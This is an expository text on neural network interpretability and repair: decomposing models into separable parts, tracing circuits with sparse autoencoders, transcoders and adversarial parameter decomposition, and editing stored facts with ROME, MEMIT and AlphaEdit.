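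Testing modules individually catches some faults that testing the reassembled network would miss. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) reports such a test, in which each module was accurate on its own class but failed on the others.

### The decompositionality contract

Overall accuracy is a forgiving measure of a split because most inputs are easy. A decompositionality contract is stricter. It compares the original classifier with its reassembled components and sets three conditions:

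- **Agreement near decision boundaries.** A decision boundary is where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. Among the 20% of inputs where the top score beats the runner-up by the least, the two versions may disagree on at most 10%.
- **Limited overlap.** For any two components, the units they share may make up at most half of all the units that either one uses.
- **Smaller parts.** Each component must leave out at least 30% of the original's units.

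The limit on overlap excludes the trivial solution in which the components are all nearly the same network. One pruning method, which removes weights individually, produced 14 components that disagreed with the original on only 1% of the close calls but overlapped by as much as 99%.

A small BERT model (a transformer that reads text) met the contract when sorting text into 14 classes, with 5% disagreement and at most 36% overlap. The same kind of model failed when sorting news into four classes, where disagreement reached 21%. Two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, also failed because their components were never both distinct enough and able to keep the original answers. A plausible reason is that image classifiers build many classes from the same visual features, while the text classifier that passed had more units specific to a class. But this is a guess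 based on a handful of models, and one of the two language classifiers also failed.

Even in the successful split, the component for one of the 14 classes disagreed with the original network on 51% of its close calls. The other components' scores compensated for this in the final comparison, so an engineer could rely on the whole assembly but not on a test of that component alone.

Separate parts might also reduce the memory needed for formal verification, which means proving that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in some range. For large networks, these proofs need a great deal of memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes a method called CoVeNN to reduce it. As Duong presents it, CoVeNN cuts the network into consecutive sub-networks and assumes some property of the values passed between them, for instance that a certain value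 stays between 0 and 5. It then tries to prove each assumption and refines it according to the outcome. This should save memory because each proof covers only one sub-network.

This doesn't require a network with naturally separate functions, since any layered network can be cut between layers. CoVeNN adds a specification of each boundary, which a characterised interface has and an ordinary network lacks. It is not yet known whether components that meet the decompositionality contract are also easier to verify.

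### Rotations and linear maps

All these splits assign whole neurons or weights to parts, so they can miss a valid separation. Suppose function A adds 3 to the first of two neurons, and function B adds 2 to both. The neurons then have values 5 and 2. Switching off the first neuron removes A, but it also removes half of B's pattern. The difference between the two values, 5 − 2 = 3, depends only on A, and the second value depends only on B. Setting the difference to zero and keeping the second value therefore removes A and leaves 2 and 2, which is B's pattern.

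Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of separability. The strictest requires the two functions to use separate neurons. The next allows a rotation of the activation space to put them on separate axes, and the loosest allows a bounded linear map to do so. The example needs a linear map because A's direction (1, 0) and B's direction (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation preserves angles. If the directions were only one degree apart, the map would have to magnify a tiny difference, along with any noise. The bound therefore limits the ratio between the map's greatest and smallest stretch, known as its condition number, which is 1 for a rotation.

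The map is trained so that one block of the new coordinates is enough for task A, another is enough for task B, and a residual block holds everything else. Then, at every time step as the network runs, the map is applied, one block is set to zero, and the result is converted back to the original coordinates.

They tested this on 256-unit recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. Some learned 11 tasks at once. Two of these tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, have no computation in common. The 11-task networks computed each unit's activation from its input using either softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, or tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The motion-and-colour networks used tanh.

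| Double dissociation index | Separate neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing away / stronger stimulus, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Pointing away / stronger stimulus, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion / colour, tanh | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

The tanh networks do have separable parts, at least for these pairs of tasks, but a tester who looked only at single neurons would have concluded that they had none. An engineer who knows the map can switch off one part without much harming the other. The choice between softplus and tanh was enough to determine whether the separation showed up in single neurons.

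The 0.47 figure is the best result among all the block sizes and condition-number settings that Saha and colleagues tried. In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation even though every rotation is also a linear map, which suggests that the search doesn't always find the best map. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because the search may have missed parts that exist.

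Tasks that share a computation did not separate. In one such pair, both tasks required comparing two stimuli, which were shown together in one task and separated by a delay in the other. The best linear score was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. These low scores are correct, since ablating a comparison that both tasks use should break both. They also mean that parts defined by whole tasks are of little use for repairing a step the tasks share.

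### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separable parts in pretrained vision and language models, using retrieval tests rather than ablation. For vision, they rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles and used the results to train a map that puts content in one block and style in another. They then took 100 new scenes in 100 new styles and checked which images lay closest together in each block. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. The ratio was 7 when the map was a rotation and 1.1, barely above chance, when the blocks were made of whole neurons. Most of the other image models showed a similar pattern, but in the ResNet family of convolutional networks style hardly separated from content.

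For language, one block was meant to hold grammar and the other meaning. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the meaning block was 94% worse than the grammar block at finding a sentence with the same grammatical form, and the grammar block was 66% worse at finding a paraphrase. Splitting the model by whole neurons gave gaps of only 33% and 16%, respectively.

These results show that the information can be sorted into blocks, but not that the model uses the blocks separately, or at all. In the motion-and-colour networks, a single direction in the activations accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, so the motion could be read from it. Yet removing that direction lowered accuracy by less than half a percent. Trying to repair the network's judgement of motion along that direction would probably have achieved nothing. A language model's grammar block is likewise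 only a candidate for a component until somebody ablates it and finds that the model's grammar suffers while its handling of meaning survives.

### Why an unrestricted map fits anything

A linear map finds parts that a rotation misses, so a researcher might also allow non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences for a related kind of test, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for a map that matches each of its variables to a part of the network's activations. For example, a model has to complete "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names recur in the same order or the reverse order. The researcher replaces the contents of the part thought to hold this variable with those from another sentence, then checks whether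 the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps for which the two answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order (along with a technical condition on the set of inputs). If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the test is meant to find in the network.

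The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With a non-linear map, untrained Pythia models with random weights reached 100% on the task with the names. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model. Using only linear maps isn't a complete safeguard, though, because some also scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves.

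A positive result is informative only if the same procedure could have given a negative one. The simplest way to check is to run it on a case where there is nothing to find, such as an untrained copy of the network. If a map does as well there as on the trained network, the map reflects nothing that training added. Saha and colleagues used other controls on the motion-and-colour networks. Random maps with exactly the same stretches as the trained ones scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the real ones. They also tried to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category, which should be impossible because the content determines the category. The method failed, as expected.

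The map also has to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear map on names that hadn't appeared in its training, accuracy was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised its examples. The tester should also decide how much stretch to permit before looking at the results. In the vision experiments, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, although the separation also appeared with maps that had far lower condition numbers.

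A result that passes these checks still concerns two functions that somebody chose in advance. Testing fifty functions in pairs would take 1,225 comparisons, and it is not yet known whether a single map can separate many functions at once. Someone diagnosing a faulty model usually starts with a wrong output from the model and doesn't know which functions to compare.

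## Tracing a failure inside a dense network

If a language model continues "The princess lost" with "his", someone who wants to know why has to choose which units of the model to examine, find the ones that affected this word, reduce them to a circuit small enough to read, and test the circuit. A poor choice of units can go unnoticed even after the test, because the resulting circuit may still reproduce the word.

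### Choosing the units

A network's architecture already divides it into layers, attention heads and neurons. There are few layers to test, but each does many things at once. Neurons are smaller units and are sometimes good enough, as in the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Where features are in superposition, though, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a second network to find better units.

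A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector *h* at one point in the model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers *f*, called latents, and rebuilds *h* from them:

f = ReLU(Ah + a),  h′ = Bf + b

Here A and B are learned matrices, and a and b are learned offsets. Training brings h′ as close to h as possible while keeping all but a few latents at zero on each token. If the model stores features in overlapping directions, each latent should come to match one feature.

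A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. A researcher can then read the layer as a short list of active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent also helps predict the outputs of later layers. Researchers use these latents to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the latents active on one prompt, and its edges estimate how much each node influenced later nodes and the output.

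The rebuilt activations are never exact, so the model performs worse when they replace the originals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss as pretraining compute recovered, the share of the model's original pretraining compute needed to reach the same performance. It cites a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. When the autoencoder's output replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4, the model performed only as well as it had after 10% of its pretraining.

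They also replaced all four MLP layers of a small language model with transcoders. The original model's loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token) was 2.71. The best transcoders added only 0.18 when each received the original model's activations as input. When transcoders trained on those activations instead received the slightly wrong ones produced by earlier transcoders, they added 2.9 to 3.5, which typically divides the probability of the correct token by 20 or 30. Transcoders trained on the slightly wrong activations added as little as 0.32 on inputs of that kind, but 1.6 to 2.2 on the original ones.

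Transcoders trained on one another's errors had evidently learned to correct those errors, as in the correction cascades that the Google engineers warned about. Someone tracing a failure through such a replacement may find a mechanism that the original network lacks. The list of parts also depends on how many latents the researcher chooses. In a comparison of per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, 57% of the latents in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them.

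### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers commonly measure how much a part mattered in two ways. They can multiply what the part added to the residual stream by the model's output weights, which gives its direct contribution to a logit, or they can ablate the part and see how far the logit falls. Ablation should show the larger effect, since it also removes the part's input to later parts. Causal tracing, which researchers use to locate stored facts, instead restores parts of a damaged run.

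In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with seven billion parameters. They found that when they disrupted one layer, later layers partly compensated for most prompts and layers, which researchers call self-repair. Their 1,209 prompts each called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the right answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

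Self-repair can make a part look less important under ablation than it is. Suppose an early part adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, a later part subtracts 70% of what the early part adds, or 2.8, and everything else adds 3, for a total of 4.2. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction and leaves 3. The logit falls by only 1.2, although the part contributed 4, so a search that ranks parts by ablation will rank this one too low.

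A later part that acts only as a backup could produce the same two totals. It might add nothing while the early part works and 2.8 when the early part is gone, with everything else adding 0.2. The total would then be 4 + 0 + 0.2 = 4.2 before the ablation and 0 + 2.8 + 0.2 = 3 after it. Halving the early part's contribution separates the two explanations. If the later part constantly opposes the early part, the total is 2 − 1.4 + 3 = 3.6, halfway between the original totals, but if it is a backup that hasn't switched on yet, the total is 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2.

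Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a version of this test on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single attribute, and set the neuron's activation to

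a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

where m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements and Δ is the partner's value minus the original one. A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict at each dose. For 68 of 81 parts, the contribution depended on the dose with a reliable slope:

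contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was negative for 52 of these parts, which the researchers call counterweights, and positive for 16. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses that the researchers had held back, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This pattern is consistent with constant opposition, which doesn't require a mechanism to detect that the neuron is missing.

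An earlier paper, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), ablated single attention heads on ordinary pretraining text and described self-repair as imperfect and noisy. Part of that noise may come from the ablations. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average changes its activation by a different amount on every prompt, so the later parts respond by different amounts. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task, at one answer word, and chose the later parts because their output weights involved words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may be quite different elsewhere.

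When other parts of a network counteract a faulty neuron, they complicate its repair as well as the search for it. If an engineer deletes the neuron, those parts will start to shift the network's output because nothing balances them anymore. The engineer could see this before the deletion by weakening the neuron in steps and recording how later parts respond at each step.

Some behaviours have backups that the first search misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them in GPT-2 Small, on the task of working out which of two people receives something, by removing the main circuit and searching again. It compares how much removing the main heads hurts the whole model with how much it hurts the circuit alone. The two differed by 0.47 for the circuit without backups, and still by 0.30 for the version that earlier researchers had documented. On the same task, Ahmad and colleagues found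 that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule, all as counterweights, so at least some reported backups may have been active all along.

A second search doesn't always find a backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models used for animacy (the difference between living and lifeless things), then searched what was left. The second search found almost nothing in any of the models. It looked for compact circuits, though, so it could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

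### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even if the search finds a circuit that passes the faithfulness test, a different circuit might pass it too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of this problem, in which two circuits preserve the model's performance but share few connections. It measures overlap by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share ten have an overlap of 10/190, or about 5%.

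This happens even when researchers can check every possibility. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions that found several circuits with no errors, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. It also describes work on the task with two people in which different sentence templates led to systematically different circuits. An engineer who repairs the circuit found with one template therefore needs to test the repair on other templates.

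The usual faithfulness test makes this more likely, because it tests the circuit only with the entire rest of the network turned off. Suppose two parts outside the circuit add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, so the circuit passes, but removing either one alone would change the answer. A stricter test would try many combinations, including partial ablations.

### Splitting the weights into rank-one parts

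Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire, built this stricter test into the way they look for parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, which they published in May 2026, splits the model's own weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activation points along the direction V and adds that multiple of U to the output. The edit to the linear memory, *dk*ᵀ, had the same form. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can separate functions in superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for.

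Splitting a matrix this way is easy, since infinitely many sums give the same W. The method looks for a split in which each token needs only a few of the terms. A second network, the causal importance function, reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a score *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. A score of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay. A score of 0 means that one can remove any fraction of it, in any combination with other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the output. To test the scores, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

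m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 gets whatever strength r happens to be. The model then runs with the altered weights, and its output should match the original.

There are too many combinations of r to try them all, so the method picks some in two ways. Random ablation draws each r at random. Adversarial ablation starts from some values of r and adjusts them along the gradient to make the output as wrong as possible. Training without adversarial ablation gave decompositions that looked acceptable on average, but an optimiser could find values of r that made the output worse than random.

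Five terms make up the quantity that training minimises:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under the most damaging r found | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Change in output under random r | 0.5 |
| Importance | High scores, so that few subcomponents count as necessary | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are necessary on many tokens | 0.0001 |
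| Remainder | The size of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The weights differ so much because the terms are on different scales. The two reconstruction terms use the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The importance term adds up *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, so by the end the term is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

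The frequency term helps keep unrelated functions in separate subcomponents. If a subcomponent is fully important on s tokens of a batch, its penalty is s × log₂(1 + s). One subcomponent that serves two unrelated functions on 512 tokens has a penalty of about 4,600. Two subcomponents that each serve one function on 256 tokens have a combined penalty of about 4,100. The importance term alone would give a penalty of 512 in both cases, so it would not favor separating the functions.

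Testing combinations also rules out a decomposition that explains nothing. Someone could invent a separate weight matrix for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark only that matrix as important for the text. The output would match the model's perfectly with all the other matrices switched off, but it would be nonsense with some of them partly on, as random and adversarial ablation require.

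### What the decomposition found in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer trained on general text. They allotted 38,912 subcomponents to its 24 weight matrices. Training the decomposition left 9,972 of them in use, and the average token needed 205, or about 2% of those. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders used more latents when more were available.

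How much of the model this captures depends on which subcomponents stay on:

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All these versions leave out Δ. The percentages look worse than the losses because a model improves very slowly late in training, so a loss only 0.01 higher corresponds to 18% less compute. But the 82% figure is evidence only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. Someone who reads just the 205 subcomponents that matter for a token is studying a model that recovers about 12% of the compute.

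Replacing only the MLP layers with their important subcomponents added 0.32 to 0.42 to the loss, whichever kind of activations they received as input. The best transcoders added less on the kind they were trained on, but far more on the other kind. The subcomponents are more useful for tracing a fault because their results are steadier and they are pieces of the model's actual weights, which can be edited in place.

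The decomposition isn't unique either. When the researchers ran it again from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the U directions and 0.52 for the V directions, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the standard way. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct set of parts. If they are right, two engineers tracing the same fault could reasonably produce different lists of parts.

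### Why the model writes "her"

One of their case studies traces a correct prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance scores for this one prediction, aiming to use as few subcomponents as possible.

To see whether this search needed adversarial ablation, they also ran it without ablating adversarially, and just turned off everything outside the circuit. Six subcomponents were then enough, and they form two pathways. The first starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to the word. A subcomponent in the last attention layer carries the information that the word is female to the position of "lost", and another uses it to raise the logit for "her". The second pathway starts at "lost", where two subcomponents in the third layer's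 MLP respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, and under random ablation of the rest it is 0.969. The six also work on a new sentence, "The lady lost her crown". By most standards this would be an excellent circuit, and an engineer could explain it in a minute.

Four steps of adversarial ablation bring the probability of "her" below 0.0005. The subcomponents left out of the six-part circuit as irrelevant can overturn the prediction completely when some of them are on and others off. An earlier sign that the circuit was incomplete was that it gives "her" a probability of 0.895, while the full model gives it 0.586. The circuit is missing whatever lowers that probability in the model. Its six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words.

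The main version of the search, which included adversarial ablation, kept 150 subcomponents:

| Probability of "her" | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Everything else at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial ablation | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The whole model gives 0.586. The six correspond almost exactly to the strongest pathways among the 150, so the short explanation includes real parts of the computation but leaves out most of the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain the whole larger graph. They calculated its edges by multiplying three numbers: how sensitive one subcomponent is to another, how active the other one is, and its importance score. Each edge shows how strong an influence was on this prompt but not what it would be if the activations changed, and the graph alone isn't enough to compute the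 model's answer.

"The prince lost his crown" is a more useful comparison for our imaginary fault. Its circuit has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. The short version again has six, and when the researchers ran the princess sentence through those six alone, the model predicted "his". This suggests that "his" may be the default, which the model overrides when it receives information that the person is female. Removing one subcomponent of the last attention layer from the full model changes the top prediction from "her" to "his", which fits this idea. If the model wrote "his" for a princess, the fault might be a missing signal, which an engineer could overlook by searching only for parts that promoted "his".

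Finding a part doesn't tell us whether it is safe to change. The first layer's subcomponent for femaleness, for example, responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range of other text, perhaps mostly scientific.

In a second case study, the usual test gave a plainly wrong result. After "< u , v" the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. This falls to 0.015 when the second attention layer's important output subcomponents are removed from the full model at the position of "v", so that layer clearly matters. But when the researchers removed the same subcomponents from the 158-part circuit and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed at about 1. Under adversarial ablation it fell to 0.021, in line with the full model.

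### How strong should the adversarial test be?

An adversarial test can also be too strict. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3, too little to change the prediction. But if an optimiser removes all the negative ones and keeps all the positive ones, the remaining circuits shift the logit by about 5, which changes the prediction even though it didn't depend on any one of them.

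To make this harder, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the whole decomposition with one set of r values shared across a batch of texts. Noise that happens to help on one text should cancel out over many, but a real flaw in the decomposition would show up on all of them. Even so, their decomposition withstands only a limited attack. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, and they have no principled way to choose the number of steps.

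This makes the figure of 150 less certain than it looks. The princess circuit concerns a single sentence, so noise can't average out across texts. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since the search would otherwise have dropped them. But that role might be to withstand the ablations, which never happen when the model runs normally. The search would probably have kept more subcomponents under a stronger attack and fewer under a weaker one. The six-part circuit is too small by any of these standards, but the right size for a repair depends on which changes the engineer intends to make. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest that a decomposition has to withstand the ablations people will realistically perform with it.

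### Changing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent really is a separate part, it should be possible to change what it does and leave the rest of the model alone. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that "o" would follow ":" or "=" in an emoticon but not in ordinary text. In the third layer's MLP they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one, kept its V direction, and replaced its U direction with one that raises the logit of "o":

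W′ = W − (U + αu)Vᵀ

Here u is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading along V is negative on emoticons. The edit needed no further training. As in the linear memory, it doesn't affect activations at right angles to V.

The edit made "o" more likely after the start of an emoticon. The researchers measured side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models, once on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and once on text from the whole data set where the subcomponent was unimportant. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change while affecting predictions on the surrounding text as little as possible.

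An adapter trained on ten examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit when measured on the surrounding text, but a worse one on text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples beat the hand edit on both. So knowing the part gave an advantage only when there were few examples to train on. The adapters also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's importance scores to choose the training examples. Finding the part may be most useful for choosing the right data for an ordinary repair.

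Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The femaleness subcomponent would have been a harder test because it has an unrelated second use. The team also used the first editing technique they tried, and a U direction that avoids disturbing the last layer might work better.

### The price of the search

The decomposition took more compute than training the model. It used about 13 billion tokens, compared with about 52 billion for the original training, but going by the dimensions the researchers report, its causal importance function has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this function alone took about twice the compute of the original training. The repeated runs with ablated weights added more. The transcoders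 in the same comparison took far less compute and were trained on 500 million tokens each, about 1% of the number used to train the model.

An engineer does most of this work once per model. After that, each new failure requires a search over the existing subcomponents, which took 2,000 optimisation steps for the princess sentence, and someone has to read the result. Published figures for the human hours this takes are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the 10,000 most active subcomponents from up to 30 examples each, and noticed that some labels missed part of what a subcomponent did. Reading gets easier with practice on related failures. Someone who had understood all 150 subcomponents of the princess circuit would find only 65 new ones in the prince circuit.

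None of this has yet worked on a large model. The decomposed model has 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the models in which Ahmad and colleagues studied self-repair, and the researchers expect to need better adversarial optimisation and a better causal importance function to go further. Sparse autoencoders already work at the scale of GPT-4, but with their usual loss of accuracy. Training a model with few connections from the start is another way to get smaller circuits. For a model that already exists, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing it only on the kind of text where it fails. That might take much less computation and would often be enough to find the fault, though it would not show what the same weights do on other text.

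## Editing a stored fact and checking what else changed

Decomposing a whole model to trace its failures takes a lot of work, but there is a much quicker routine for correcting a wrong fact. Researchers locate the layers that seem to supply the fact, compute a change to one or a few weight matrices, apply it, and test the model. In this work, a fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle". Many experiments replace a true object with a false one, because the unedited model is unlikely to give the false answer already.

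### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model on the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about.
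3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399.

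Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about a subject when its name is complete, and that later attention layers copy the result to the position where the model answers.

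### The weight change

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first produces the activations of the layer's neurons, and the second turns those activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a linear memory of the kind in which an edit spreads according to the cosine between keys. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), uses three quantities:

- **The key, k,** is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name. ROME averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the name, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context.
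- **The value, v,** is an output that would make the model give the new answer. Gradient descent finds it without changing any weights. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, to limit changes in what the model treats the subject as.
- **The covariance term, C,** is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction.

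The edited matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,  Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, but the edit also changes the answers for other keys. C shifts these side effects from keys that ordinary text uses often to keys it uses rarely. Suppose keys have only two numbers, and ordinary text uses the first much more, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We want to increase the answer for the key (1, 1) by 1. The plain edit to a linear memory would increase both weights by 0.5, which also increases the answer for the common key (1, 0) by 0.5. ROME increases the weights by 0.01 and 0.99, so the answer for the common key increases by only 0.01, but the answer for the rare key (0, 1) increases by 0.99.

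ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the shifts that their answers need, MEMIT adds

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to W. Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much old knowledge counts against new. Computing all the edits together limits interference among them. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME insists on getting the new answer exactly right, while MEMIT accepts some error in it to reduce the error in old answers. With C₀ set to the same 100 and 1 as before, MEMIT would move the edited answer by only 0.50, and the rare key's answer by 0.50 instead of 0.99.

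MEMIT also spreads each change evenly over several layers (layers 3 through 8 in GPT-J), so that no single matrix has to change much. It edits the lowest layer first and recomputes the activations after each edit, because editing one layer changes the keys that reach the next.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed, tries to rule out damage to old facts altogether. It allows changes only along directions that the old keys, K₀, don't use, known as their null space. Its update is

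Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where P is a matrix that removes every direction the old keys use. The columns of Kₚ are the keys of earlier edits, which the term containing them protects from being overwritten, and I (the identity matrix) keeps the change small. Since PK₀ = 0, adding Δ to W leaves every answer in the sample of old facts exactly as it was. If ordinary text never used the second number in the two-number example, AlphaEdit would change only the second weight, and the common key's answer wouldn't move at all.

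In practice the guarantee is approximate. AlphaEdit estimates K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the number of dimensions in the keys, so a direction is rarely completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01.

### Testing one edit

In one edit, Meng and colleagues used ROME to change the field that GPT-2 XL associated with Pierre Curie from physics to medicine. The edited model completed "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine", as intended, and did the same when the prompt was reworded. Given an opening about a favourite scientist, it wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine.

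An edit should leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL wrongly described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, and after the ROME edit it still placed him in astronomy. Two other editing methods changed his field to medicine along with Curie's.

Implied facts are harder to judge. The unedited model wrote that Curie often collaborated with his wife Marie on radiation research. The edited model named Joseph Lister, "a fellow physician", as a collaborator. If Curie had been a doctor, he might well have had different colleagues, so it isn't clear whether the change is a side effect or a sensible consequence of the edit.

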